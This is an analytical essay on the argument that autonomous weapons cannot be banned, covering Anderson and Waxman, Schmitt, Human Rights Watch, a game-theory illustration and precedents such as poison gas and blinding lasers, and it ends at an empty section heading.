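# The inevitability objection to banning autonomous weapons

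## What the objection claims and who makes it

Some scholars of the law of war argue that no treaty can keep autonomous weapons off the battlefield, because the weapons give armed forces an advantage and draw on technology that civilian industry is developing anyway. They conclude that law should shape how states build and use these weapons rather than prohibit them.

The argument's main proponents are two American law professors, Kenneth Anderson of American University and Matthew Waxman of Columbia. They set it out in December 2012 in "Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers", an essay for the Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford, and revised it in April 2013 in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, whose subtitle begins "Why a Ban Won't Work". Michael Schmitt of the US Naval War College opposed a ban in the same months, on largely different grounds.

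### Terms and legal background

Under a US Department of Defense directive of November 2012, a weapon is autonomous if it can choose and attack targets on its own after a person has switched it on. The definition includes weapons that a person supervises and can override, as long as they need no more human input to attack.

Human Rights Watch, an advocacy group that wants a ban, sorts weapons by a person's role in the decision to fire. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only what a person has told it to attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets without any human input. Schmitt (2013), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, matched these categories with those the Defense Department labels as semi-autonomous,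 human-supervised autonomous and fully autonomous. A missile that locks onto a target the pilot has chosen is semi-autonomous. The American Patriot and Israel's Iron Dome, which shoot down incoming missiles and rockets, are human-supervised.

The two sides do not always define autonomous weapons the same way. Human Rights Watch calls for a ban on "fully autonomous weapons", which include both weapons with the human out of the loop and weapons whose supervisor could not realistically intervene. The US definition is wider and includes missile defenses that have been in service for years, which Human Rights Watch has not suggested banning, as Schmitt and Thurnher note in *Out of the Loop* (2013).

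Anderson and Waxman also distinguish automation from autonomy. An automated machine carries out precisely programmed actions in a controlled setting, while an autonomous one generates its own actions to cope with a changing and unpredictable setting. This is a stricter test than the Defense Department's. The Phalanx gun on US warships can detect incoming missiles by preset values such as speed and altitude and fire on them automatically, which meets the Department's definition, but it adapts very little. Anderson and Waxman use both tests, so the meaning of a given sentence depends on which one they are using.

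The legal argument depends on a few rules of international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and to direct attacks only at military targets. Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state developing or acquiring a new weapon to check whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States never joined the Protocol, but its military conducts such reviews anyway.

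### The exchange of 2012 and 2013

Calls for a ban are older than the dispute with Human Rights Watch. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a small coalition of critics, called for one in a 2010 statement, and "Robot Soldiers" replied to such proposals. Anderson and Waxman mention neither the Defense Department's directive nor the Human Rights Watch report, although both came out the month before the essay. They had presumably finished writing by then, since they suggest directives by the secretary of defense as something the government might try one day.

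Human Rights Watch wrote the November 2012 report *Losing Humanity: The Case against Killer Robots* with the human rights clinic at Harvard Law School. The report called for a preemptive ban on the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons, meaning a treaty that prohibits them before armed forces have deployed them. It also argued that, on an "initial evaluation", such weapons appeared incapable of obeying the key principles of existing international humanitarian law.

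Schmitt published a point-by-point rebuttal in February 2013. In April, Anderson and Waxman released a revised version of their paper, which now argued mainly against Human Rights Watch. That month a coalition of non-governmental organizations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which Human Rights Watch coordinated. Anderson and Waxman (2017), in *Debating Autonomous Weapon Systems, Their Ethics, and Their Regulation Under International Law*, later called *Losing Humanity* the campaign's manifesto. In May, Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, an army lieutenant colonel who also taught at the Naval War College, expanded Schmitt's reply into a full article, both writing in a personal capacity.

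### Two versions of the claim

In their 2012 essay, Anderson and Waxman predict that lethal autonomous machines "will inevitably enter the future battlefield", though one small step at a time. They illustrate the steps with a small armed robot that scouts for peacekeepers under threat from snipers. At first the robot recognizes an enemy weapon and alerts a soldier, who decides whether to fire. In the next model the robot starts the attack and the soldier can only veto it. Engineers then cut the radio link because an enemy can jam or hack it, which leaves the robot to its own programming. Each change solves a problem such as speed or jamming, so an autonomous weapon can result without anyone having set out to build one.

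Four months later, in their 2013 paper, Anderson and Waxman applied the prediction to automation instead. They call the "steady march of automation" "frankly inevitable", in weapons as in cars and financial trading. They expect many factors to push automation into genuine autonomy in some circumstances, but say that genuine autonomy "will probably remain rare for the foreseeable future" and will depend on special needs such as reaction speed. They add that the prediction is not "a veiled threat", that people can still steer the technology, and that sensible regulation is both possible and desirable.

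They grew more careful about the benefits too. In 2012 they wrote of humanitarian advantages "created" by precision, and in 2013 of advantages that it "may" create. But over the same four months they came to argue more strongly against a treaty. In 2012 they thought that agreement on what counts as a prohibited weapon would "likely be unattainable", and in 2013 they dropped the "likely". They had first called prohibition "ethically questionable" and later called it "normatively dubious, indeed wrong".

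Anderson and Waxman also drop their careful wording in the conclusion, where the first sentence repeats the 2012 claim that the "development and deployment of autonomous weapon systems" is inevitable. This is compatible with their more careful statement, since a weapon can be certain to appear and still be rare. But the inevitability of automation does not show that a ban must fail. Armed forces could automate navigation, sensing and flight without limit while their governments agreed to keep a person in charge of each attack, and a ban on fully autonomous weapons would forbid only removing that person. To show that a ban must fail, Anderson and Waxman also need to predict that some weapons will operate without such a person whatever governments sign. They hedge this prediction in the introduction and assert it in the conclusion. The conclusion is safer on the Defense Department's broad definition,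 but only because supervised missile defenses already counted as autonomous under it.

In the same sentence, they make a narrower claim, that a global ban would be ineffective against the states whose acquisition of the weapons "would be most dangerous". Even if they are right, a treaty might still restrain other states.

### Schmitt's distinction between weapon and use

Schmitt builds his case on a distinction between weapons that are unlawful in themselves and unlawful uses of lawful weapons. Biological weapons are unlawful in themselves, so an army that uses one breaks the law even if it hits only enemy troops. A rifle is lawful, but a soldier who shoots a civilian with it has used it unlawfully. Schmitt's main complaint is that *Losing Humanity* blurs this distinction.

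Human Rights Watch wrote that fully autonomous weapons would be unable to sense the difference between soldiers and civilians. Schmitt replies that even a weapon with no such ability can be lawful, because some battlefields contain no civilians. His examples are a tank formation in remote desert and warships far from shipping routes. His precedent is the Scud missile, which Iraq fired in the Gulf War of 1990–91. Scuds were too inaccurate to hit military targets inside cities reliably, so launching them at cities was unlawful, but an army could lawfully fire them at troops in the open.

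An autonomous weapon is therefore unlawful in itself only if it cannot discriminate between targets in any of the circumstances it is intended for. A system meant to attack people in cities would need sensors and software good enough to tell fighters from residents, while one meant for empty desert would need only dependable limits on where it can go. A weapon that passes this test is still subject to the rules on use, and Schmitt puts most weight on the duty to choose the means of attack that endangers civilians least. If a human-controlled weapon would do the same job with less harm to civilians and no significant risk to its operator, the commander may not use the autonomous one. Schmitt applies the same reasoning against a ban, because prohibiting an autonomous weapon where it would do less harm would leave the commander free to use a lawful but more harmful alternative.

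This is a strong answer to the claim that existing law already prohibits the whole class of weapons. It is weaker against the proposal for a new treaty, because states can agree to prohibit a weapon that existing law permits. Against a treaty, Schmitt has to rely on the possible benefits to civilians, and he admits that nobody could yet say whether the weapons would provide them.

He says little about inevitability. He notes that the United States fielded no fully autonomous weapons and planned no lethal ones beyond supervised local defenses, but adds that at some point such systems "will find their way into the battlespace". His legal argument does not depend on that prediction. He considers a ban premature because no fully autonomous weapon had moved past the design stage. He thinks it unlikely that any state will seriously consider a ban until governments better understand both the dangers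 and the combat value of these weapons, which leaves open what states might do once they know more.

Schmitt and Thurnher go further on military need. They expect that staffing costs, vulnerable communications and the pace of combat "will likely drive" the United States to stop keeping a human in the loop for lethal decisions. A force without fully autonomous weapons, they write, will "inevitably" fall behind its enemy's decision cycle and lose the initiative. "Inevitably" here describes the disadvantage of going without the weapons, which is a reason to expect states to want them but not a prediction that every state will get them. Schmitt and Thurnher call international consensus on a ban "highly implausible", with the same condition about better understanding. They also hold that people are never really out of the loop, since someone always decides when and where to deploy the weapon and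 what limits to program into it.

### What they want in place of a ban

None of these writers wants the weapons to go unregulated. Anderson and Waxman reject waiting until the weapons exist to regulate them. By then, they argue, engineers will have settled the design and governments will have spent the money, and a legal review tends to justify the weapons that already exist.

They are nevertheless skeptical of treaties in general, including a treaty of use rules, which would permit the weapons but limit how, where or against whom armed forces may use them. In 2012 they called ambitions for either kind of treaty misguided. In 2013 they explained that it is difficult to write use rules that are both specific and lasting. A protocol might, for example, set the level of automation allowed in naval combat between machines. The technology will soon make specific terms obsolete, and terms general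 enough to last may be too empty to be worth a treaty.

Under their alternative, the US Defense Department would first work out standards from the principles of distinction and proportionality and apply them from the research stage onward. It would then discuss them with NATO members and Asian allies, and eventually with everyone else. The United States would keep test results secret from adversaries but be open about its review procedures and the measures it uses. Early weapons could follow rules stricter than the law, such as a bar on firing when the sensors detect any person within a set distance of the target. Their international model is the *Tallinn Manual*, in which experts convened by a NATO-accredited center worked out how existing law applies to cyber warfare.

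Much depends on how well weapons reviews work. Anderson and Waxman report that US military lawyers have rejected proposed weapons, including blinding lasers in the 1990s and some cyber tools, but their source is their own interviews. Schmitt doubts that reviews will hold back autonomous weapons as a class. A review examines the weapon itself and generally leaves proportionality aside, because proportionality depends on the circumstances of each attack. Anderson and Waxman concede that their proposal "risks papering over enormous practical and policy difficulties", above all secrecy.

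By 2014 Anderson and Waxman had shifted their position on an international agreement. In *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Anderson, Reisner and Waxman, 2014), written with Reisner, a former head of the Israeli military's international law department, they accept that some international instrument is "probably needed eventually", though not a ban or a moratorium. At a minimum it would confirm that the existing law of war governs the weapons and that states must review them. It could also specify what commanders need to know before deploying one, or require an override switch or a minimum standard for sensors. It might be a new treaty, a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (the treaty under which governments discuss these weapons) or a manual like the Tallinn Manual, but with more involvement by states.

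Anderson and colleagues still hold the old doubt, but as a concern about timing. They want the instrument largely to write down practices on which states have already converged, and they warn that starting formal negotiations too early locks governments into rigid positions. They also reject "meaningful human control", the standard that supporters of a ban had begun to promote, which requires a person to exercise real judgment over each individual attack. They argue that it draws no clear line between permitted and forbidden weapons.

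Anderson and Waxman's forecast barely changed in their 2017 chapter, which says full autonomy "will likely remain rare" except where a special military need justifies the cost. They are again more confident about automation, and find it "inconceivable" that armed forces would not adopt self-driving technology if private cars come to use it. They also say the two sides tend to talk past each other, because the Defense Department's directive deals with weapons now in development while Human Rights Watch bases its case largely on predictions about the distant future.

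## Whether the reasoning holds

The case against a ban combines five claims. Civilian industry will develop the technology whatever armed forces do. Combat creates a demand for it. Autonomy increases in steps too small for a treaty to draw a line between them. The states that matter most will refuse to join, or will join and cheat. And a ban that did work would deprive armed forces of weapons that might spare civilians. Most of the replies come from Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016), which rebuts sixteen contentions by opponents of a ban.

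### Civilian technology

Anderson and Waxman argue that the United States could never have contained these capabilities by forgoing them, because other countries are developing the same automation and much of it has nothing to do with war. Self-driving cars and weapons that find their own targets both need sensors and object-recognition software. Those parts would still improve even if a government closed every military robotics laboratory.

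Some supporters of a ban accept much of this. More than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers signed the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), which called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. They warned that these weapons, unlike nuclear ones, need no costly or scarce raw materials, so any significant military power could mass-produce them cheaply.

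Human Rights Watch replies that its proposed treaty would not restrict civilian robotics. The treaty would prohibit research only on technology that has no use except in fully autonomous weapons, or that its developers explicitly intend for them. Self-driving cars and remotely controlled armed drones would stay legal. This answers the complaint that a ban would hold back useful technology, but not the worry about cheating. It may even add to that worry, since a narrow prohibition on development lets a state lawfully build more of the weapon before it breaks the treaty.

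But civilian industry supplies only the parts for autonomous weapons. Someone still has to join them to a warhead, test the weapon and issue it to troops, and a treaty can prohibit all three steps.

### Military demand

Anderson and Waxman expect demand for autonomous weapons to come mainly from the need for speed. If an aircraft maneuvers too fast for a person to control in detail, its weapons may have to fire at the same pace. They also expect someone, "maybe in China, maybe in Russia", to sell a weapon that shoots at whoever is firing and ignores bystanders. Such a weapon is far easier to build than a lawful one. Defending against it may require more autonomy, so a government that didn't want autonomous weapons could come to want them for that reason alone.

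Human Rights Watch finds that several of the supposed advantages of autonomous weapons are available without them. Weapons that leave the decision to fire with a person can use comparable tracking technology, so they can be as precise. Remote control already keeps operators out of danger. Automatic systems that follow a preprogrammed sequence can work as well as autonomous ones against incoming missiles, and more predictably.

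The reply is weakest on jamming. Human Rights Watch objects that a weapon cut off from its operator could make poor choices with nobody able to override it. This is a good reason to fear the weapon, but Human Rights Watch doesn't say what a commander should use instead when the enemy has jammed the radio link. It also offers no other way to save on cost and staff if one force can field many weapons without an operator for each.

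Its other argument is that the advantage will not last. Rivals will copy the technology, costs will fall, and every state will end up worse off than before the race began. The open letter likewise predicts that autonomous weapons will become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", available to terrorists and warlords as well as armies. The signatories call an arms race "virtually inevitable", but only if a major military power pushes ahead, and they want a ban to prevent that.

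A fading advantage gives governments a good reason to want a mutual agreement, but not to hold back alone. A state that expects its rivals to catch up in five years may still want the five-year lead, and will certainly not want a rival to have it instead.

### Drawing the line

Anderson and Waxman concede that a fully autonomous weapon is easy to define in the abstract, but they expect it to be hard to judge whether a particular weapon's operator has a robust enough role for it to count as supervised. The answer may depend less on the machine than on the people running it. If they lack the time or training to make a real decision, a weapon that its makers regard as supervised is in effect autonomous, so two armies could own the same machine and only one of them would be violating a ban.

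Something similar can happen when software only proposes targets. *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025) cites a press report on Lavender, an Israeli system that does this. One source in the report described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a strike.

According to Human Rights Watch, governments negotiating disarmament treaties have usually settled the detailed definitions last, as they did with landmines and cluster munitions, and most states with a public position already agreed on the core idea of a weapon that selects and engages targets without human control. This is a fair answer to governments that refuse to start negotiating without a definition. It does not show that they would find one, because human control is a relation between a machine and its operator, not a physical object like a landmine.

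A legal standard can be useful without being exact. Anderson and Waxman want proportionality to govern autonomous weapons, though they describe its comparison of civilian harm with military advantage as "apples and oranges" and say there is no accepted formula for specific cases. If armed forces can work with that standard, they could presumably work with an inexact standard for human control.

The computer scientist Noel Sharkey has tried to write one. Sharkey (2012) had already disputed the prediction in the title of an article, "The evitability of autonomous robot warfare". He later proposed four conditions for meaningful human control, which O’Connell, in *Banning Autonomous Weapons* (2023), endorses. The operator must:

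- be fully aware of the context of the specific attack;
- be able to notice an unexpected change in circumstances;
- be able to suspend or abort the attack; and
- have time to deliberate about its significance.

All four describe the operator's position, so small improvements to the machine do not change where the line falls. People can still argue about how much time is enough, but that is a more ordinary legal dispute than the one Anderson and Waxman predict, in which agreement "will be unattainable".

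### Holdouts and cheating

Even a clearly defined ban would achieve little if the main military powers did not comply with it. Anderson and Waxman expect restrictions to win "wide superficial acceptance" but to have little influence on the states most likely to build the weapons. States that do join will be tempted to cheat, as with any arms treaty, and the technology's civilian uses make cheating easier to hide.

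Human Rights Watch relies on stigma, arguing that many states outside a treaty would still tend to follow it because using a prohibited weapon would damage their standing. It also considers a ban easier to enforce than rules limiting where and for what purposes the weapons may be used, because any use would be a violation and monitors wouldn't have to work out in every case whether a state had kept to the limits.

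Evidence on whether stigma restrains states that have not joined a ban has to come from earlier treaties. The claim about enforcement is doubtful for autonomous weapons, because someone who finds the wreck of a drone, unlike someone who finds a landmine, may be unable to tell whether it was a banned weapon or one whose last attack a person had approved.

Anderson and Waxman cannot dismiss stigma altogether, though, because their own proposal depends on it. They favor informal international norms partly because norms "raise the political and diplomatic costs" to adversaries of building, selling or using unlawful systems. If disapproval can give an informal norm that effect, it can presumably do the same for a treaty. They could answer that major powers might accept a norm against careless weapons while rejecting one against the whole class. That may well be right, but it is a forecast about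 what governments will accept, and it does not follow from the technology alone.

### Whether autonomy could spare civilians

The fifth claim is that prohibition would sacrifice humanitarian benefits. Anderson and Waxman argue that autonomous weapons might one day discriminate between targets better than soldiers do, and that if governments prohibit even the research, future generations will never find out what benefits they lost.

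Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law at Copenhagen, made a fuller version of this argument in a 2023 article. Three critics replied in 2025, and Heller answered them in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*. Under his test, a state may use an autonomous weapon in a given situation only if the weapon would comply with international humanitarian law at least as well as human soldiers, and the state must show that it would. He thinks weapons may pass the test fairly soon in the air and at sea, and perhaps never in close fighting in cities. He says he will join the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots if it turns out that they cannot pass it.

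Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, call the belief that machines will outperform soldiers "an article of faith". They checked the sources of two figures that Heller used in 2023. One, 94.78% accuracy in recognizing objects, came from a company's own material. The other, "nearly 95% certainty" in spotting weapons, came from a promotional video for a product meant for places such as shopping malls and hotels. They also note that developers often train and test these systems on limited or artificial data, which is a poor guide to a battlefield.

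Heller agrees that governments should distrust corporate claims. But he replies that soldiers also meet situations their training never covered, and that no exercise can reproduce a realistic fear of death. A machine's training does not need to reproduce that fear, because a machine does not feel it.

Bo objects to comparing human and machine targeting errors. Statistics on human errors are lacking, so there is no benchmark for machines, and states have not agreed on what error rate would make a weapon indiscriminate. People and machines also work in teams, which mixes their errors. People label the data that trains the software, and the software then influences which targets people approve. Heller answers that psychological studies and records of soldiers' shooting accuracy allow an imperfect comparison.

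Heller has the stronger argument on the principle. If a weapon would kill fewer civilians, its opponents need to explain why that should not count. But his test needs data that nobody outside the armed forces is likely to see, and the state that wants the weapon would in practice judge whether it passes. Human Rights Watch reported in 2016 that fewer than 30 states were known to have any procedure for reviewing new weapons, and that states have no duty to publish the results.

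*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (*Texas National Security Review*, December 2025) argues, much as Schmitt did in 2013, that the rule of distinction governs attacks and does not condemn autonomous weapons as a class. Its central example is an enemy command center in a city, important enough that up to twenty civilian deaths would be proportionate. Five to ten civilians work there. A guided bomb would kill everyone inside. A small autonomous drone that recognizes uniforms and guns would kill all the soldiers and three to five of the civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. The law requires attackers to minimize harm to civilians, so the paper concludes that the commander must use the drone.

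That follows from the numbers, but the example compares only two weapons. A remotely controlled drone of the same size would also spare most of the building, and its operator might notice that the janitor is holding a mop. Human Rights Watch's treaty would permit that drone. The humanitarian case for removing the operator therefore depends on situations where remote control fails, because the signal is jammed or the operator can't react fast enough, or where the machine's judgment is better than the operator's, and the example stipulates neither.

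Human Rights Watch doubts that the weapons would stay in such favorable settings. It points out that supporters of cluster munitions used to describe lawful attacks on isolated desert targets, but armies then used them in populated areas. Autonomous weapons permitted for narrow purposes could likewise end up in cities, or with repressive governments that alter the programming. Human Rights Watch also invokes the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delaying measures against serious or irreversible harm. This argument is less decisive than the one about spread because it can support either side. If the weapons would save civilians, a ban would also lead to irreversible harm.

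These points concern whether a ban is desirable, not whether the weapons are inevitable. They are also hard to reconcile with the other four claims, because a ban can deprive the world of a benefit only if it stops somebody from building the weapons. An objector could combine the two by saying that a ban would either fail or do harm. A more plausible version is that a ban would bind conscientious states, which would have built careful weapons, and leave careless states free. That is a serious objection, but it requires the treaty to succeed with some states and fail with others, which is very different from claiming that nothing can stop the technology.

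### Knowledge, possession and use

In popular versions of the argument, people often infer from a weapon's existence that prohibiting it is futile. When the open letter appeared in 2015, Evan Ackerman replied in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. He wrote of armed robots that "we're not going to be able to prevent them from existing", and concluded that what we really need is a way to make them ethical.

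The conclusion does not follow, because knowing how to build a weapon does not guarantee that anyone will possess or use it. Civilian progress means that people will almost certainly learn how to build autonomous weapons. But someone must still decide to pay for them, test them, train people with them and put them into service, and a government or commander must then decide to use them. A treaty can restrict possession and use even when the knowledge is widespread, as it is for many chemical weapons. Even if some state or armed group eventually has autonomous weapons, not every army necessarily will.

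The distinction is less reassuring for autonomous weapons than for nuclear ones, where scarce materials put years between knowing how to build a weapon and having one. Bo notes that developers could modify a system that proposes targets for human approval so that it attacks without that approval. A state that lawfully owns such systems might then need only a software change to own prohibited ones. It could still possess prohibited weapons without using them, and much of a treaty's effect would have to come from preventing their use.

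O'Connell, a law professor at Notre Dame, responds to the claim of inevitability by arguing that the legal principles protecting life endure whatever technology appears. If states agree to a ban and some deploy the weapons anyway, "they will be lawbreakers", and the novelty of the weapon will be no defense. She also holds that existing law already prohibits these weapons, a claim that Schmitt and *Bombs, Bots* both dispute.

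O'Connell is right that breaking a law does not repeal it. But Anderson and Waxman predict that a ban would be ineffective, and a law can be valid but ineffective. O'Connell comes closer to their point when she writes that the argument from inevitability is as old as weapons development, and that it has helped push states into accepting weapons regardless of the law, such as the first aircraft that bombed undefended cities. If she is right, predicting that a ban will fail can make it more likely to fail.

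### An illustration with two states

An example with invented numbers shows how that could happen. Two states each choose whether to deploy fully autonomous weapons or abstain. Higher numbers are better for the state that is choosing. The last two columns include a ban, which subtracts 1.5 from the number for any state that deploys, to account for stigma and sanctions.

| The state's choice | No ban, other abstains | No ban, other deploys | Ban, other abstains | Ban, other deploys |
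|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Deploy | 4 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

Without a ban, each state does better by deploying whatever the other does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other doesn't deploy, and 2 instead of 0 if the other does. Both therefore deploy and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if neither deployed. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and in this situation deployment does look inevitable.

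With the ban, a state should abstain if it expects the other to abstain, because 3 is more than 2.5, but it should still deploy if it expects the other to deploy, because 0.5 is more than 0. If it thinks the other will abstain with probability *p*, abstaining is worth 3*p* on average and deploying is worth 2.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*), or 2*p* + 0.5. Abstaining is therefore better when *p* is above one half.

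The ban can make a difference without outweighing the whole military advantage. If it lowers a deployer's payoff by less than 1, deploying is always better, and if it lowers it by more than 2, abstaining is always better. In between, the outcome depends on what each state expects the other to do.

In that middle range, a widely believed prediction can help bring itself about, even if it is sincere and has no threat behind it. Officials who read that their rival's deployment is inevitable will set *p* close to zero and recommend deploying. If officials on both sides do this, the prediction comes true and will seem to have been right about the technology all along.

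The example leaves out a great deal, most importantly verification. It assumes that every state that deploys incurs the full penalty of 1.5. If others detect a violation only some of the time, the average penalty is 1.5 multiplied by the chance of detection. Once that chance falls below two-thirds, the average penalty falls below 1 and deploying is always better again. Detection would be hard because inspectors would have to examine software and how operators actually work, and armed forces keep both secret. A state that cannot check on its rival also has less reason to expect that rival to abstain.

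The example also treats the two states as equals facing a single choice. But sanctions that would deter a small state might not deter a major power, and a state might abstain for now while keeping the software ready, which is neither of the two options in the table. The numbers also rest on the assumption that both states are better off if neither deploys than if both do. Someone who agrees with Heller about the future of these weapons could rank mutual deployment above mutual restraint, and then the two states would have no dilemma for a treaty to solve.

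## What earlier weapons bans show

Both sides of the dispute appeal to history. Anderson and Waxman argue that when a new weapon gives one side a great advantage, other armies tend to adopt it. Prohibitions may then erode until only rules on how the weapon is used remain, "as happened with military submarines and aircraft". They grant that the ban on poison gas largely held through the twentieth century. They also say many people would call the 1997 treaty against antipersonnel landmines a success, but they consider it "very much the exception rather than the rule".

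Human Rights Watch finds the same record encouraging. Governments have banned poison gas, biological and chemical weapons, landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers. Opponents of the landmine and cluster munition treaties had often said a ban would never be possible.

### Submarines and aircraft

Anderson and Waxman's first example is partly mistaken, because governments never banned submarines. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) traces attempts to limit weapons from ancient India to the present. Russia proposed a submarine ban at the 1899 Hague peace conference, but the delegates voted it down. Many people at the time expected submarines to be useful only for coastal defense. Britain proposed a ban again in 1921–22, and France and others replied that the problem was how navies used submarines, not the submarines themselves.

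Governments did adopt rules on how submarines could attack merchant ships. A warship had to warn a merchant ship before attacking it and see the crew to safety before sinking it. A submarine that surfaces to give a warning loses its main protection, and it has no room for another ship's crew. German submarines mostly kept to the rules at the start of the First World War. But Britain armed its merchant ships and told their captains they could treat any approaching submarine as hostile. In February 1915, in retaliation for a British blockade, Germany declared a war zone around the British Isles and began sinking merchant ships there without warning. It held back at times after American protests, but in January 1917 it declared unrestricted submarine warfare. Governments restated the rules in 1930 and 1936. Germany began loosening them within weeks of the outbreak of war in 1939, and the US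 Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of Pearl Harbor. Nobody has repealed the 1936 rules. The Nuremberg tribunal found that Admiral Karl Dönitz had broken them, but it did not count this toward his sentence, partly because the British and Americans had fought in much the same way.

Air warfare began with a ban. In 1899 governments agreed not to drop projectiles from balloons for five years, and in 1907 they renewed the ban and also prohibited bombarding undefended towns. A month into the First World War, a German airship bombed Liège and killed nine civilians. In 1939 Britain, France and Germany all accepted President Roosevelt's appeal to spare civilians, but Germany bombed Warsaw anyway, arguing that the city was defended. Britain and Germany showed some restraint toward each other until August 24, 1940, when German crews got lost at night and bombed central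 London by mistake. Britain retaliated against Berlin, and soon both countries were deliberately bombing each other's cities. Additional Protocol I now prohibits treating a whole city as a single target, but the law still only regulates how bombers are used.

These cases pose a problem for Anderson and Waxman, who want law to regulate how autonomous weapons are used, because most of the rules that collapsed also regulated use. They could answer that a ban on submarines would have collapsed even sooner. Scharre and Lamberth suggest instead that complete bans on submarines and military aircraft might have lasted, but no government ever tested this.

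### Poison gas

The first ban on gas, the Hague declaration of 1899, failed. It covered only gas spread by projectiles. At Ypres in April 1915, German troops opened 5,730 canisters of chlorine by hand, and Germany argued that the declaration did not apply. Britain copied the method within months. By the end of the First World War, the two sides had fired 66 million gas shells. Gas killed about 90,000 people, less than 1 percent of the war's dead.

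The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war but not their possession, and many governments reserved the right to use them in retaliation. All the major powers had chemical weapons when the Second World War began, but they hardly used them on the battlefield. The main exception was Japan, which used gas against China, a country that had none.

Scharre and Lamberth attribute this restraint mainly to fear of retaliation and to the belief that gas would not decide the war. They also borrow the economist Thomas Schelling's argument that "no gas" is a line both sides can see, while "some gas" invites dispute over how much, where and against whom. Britain and Germany failed to confine their bombing to military targets but kept to "no gas" in the same war. This is good evidence that a simple rule is easier to keep, though not conclusive, since both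 armies had already learned in the First World War that gas was a disappointing weapon.

Two later treaties, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, also prohibit developing, producing and stockpiling the weapons. The chemical treaty has an inspectorate and 193 parties, including the United States, Russia and China. In 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the members' declared stockpiles. There have been serious breaches. The Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons program after signing the 1972 treaty, and Syria used chemical weapons before and after it joined the 1993 one. In 2024 the United States accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent, against Ukrainian troops, which Russia denies.

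The ban on chemical weapons is the best counterexample to the claim that governments cannot prohibit a weapon based on civilian technology. Many chemical plants could make ingredients for poison gas, yet most governments have given it up. But inspectors can measure what is in a plant's tanks. They would find it much harder to check what a drone's software will do.

### Blinding lasers

Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons rely most on Protocol IV to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which bans blinding laser weapons, because governments agreed to it before any army had used them. They adopted it on October 13, 1995, and it took effect in July 1998. More than 100 states have joined, including the United States, Russia and China.

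Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* (2015) describes how governments gave up blinding lasers when the weapons were close to production. The United States and China were both developing them, and a Chinese company was already showing one to buyers. The International Committee of the Red Cross held expert meetings from 1989 to 1991. Participants predicted that if governments allowed development, the spread of the weapons would be "inevitable", including to terrorists and repressive governments. They thought rich countries would keep their lead for 20 or 30 years at most. The Red Cross warned that a blinding laser would cost no more than an ordinary rifle, and it later campaigned with photographs of soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War.

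Anderson and Waxman use the word "inevitable" to argue against a ban, but the experts used it to describe what would happen without one. This helped persuade armed forces that they would be better off if nobody had the weapon.

Governments also made sure they gave up very little. The protocol prohibits using or transferring lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, even if they have other combat functions, but it does not prohibit making or owning them. Armies may still use lasers to measure distance, guide weapons or dazzle people temporarily. Lasers that blind someone as a side effect of another use are legal, as are lasers designed to kill. Just Security's *To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?* calls it an apparent anomaly that the law forbids blinding people with a laser but permits incinerating them. The Pentagon announced its own policy against blinding lasers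 shortly before the United States agreed to the protocol, on condition that it did not restrict targeting and range-finding lasers.

No army is known to have used a blinding laser in war. Human Rights Watch suggests that stigma may have held back even states outside the protocol. But if the Pentagon had already decided against the weapon, armies may have left it unused largely because they did not much want it.

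In *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015), the American law professor Rebecca Crootof disputes the comparison between blinding lasers and autonomous weapons. She combined her own study of past bans with one by Sean Watts and listed twelve conditions that make a ban more likely to succeed. Among other things, it helps if the weapon is ineffective or replaceable, armies have not yet adopted it, it causes needless suffering, the ban is narrow, and others can detect violations. Blinding lasers met many of these conditions. Governments knew exactly what they were giving up, and dazzlers, which impair vision only temporarily, could often do the same job.

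Crootof finds that only one of the twelve conditions, public campaigning, favors a ban on autonomous weapons. The weapons can do things that nothing else can, such as react faster than a person. They need not cause unusual injuries, and nobody agrees on which weapons a ban would cover. She also counts them as already in use, which is true under the Defense Department's broad definition but not under the campaign's narrower one. She expects that states "may be willing to regulate what they will not prohibit" and proposes a framework treaty with protocols on matters such as accountability and proliferation.

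Human Rights Watch had acknowledged the main difference, that blinding lasers would not have transformed warfare and fully autonomous weapons might, and concluded that it makes a ban more urgent. Crootof replies that the same difference makes states less willing to agree to one. Both can be true, because the more dangerous a weapon is, the more reason there is to ban it and the less willing armies are to give it up. Crootof has the better case on whether a ban is likely, which is what the inevitability argument is about. Protocol IV shows that governments can prohibit a new weapon before using it, but they have not yet done so with one they expected to change how wars are fought.

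### Landmines and cluster munitions

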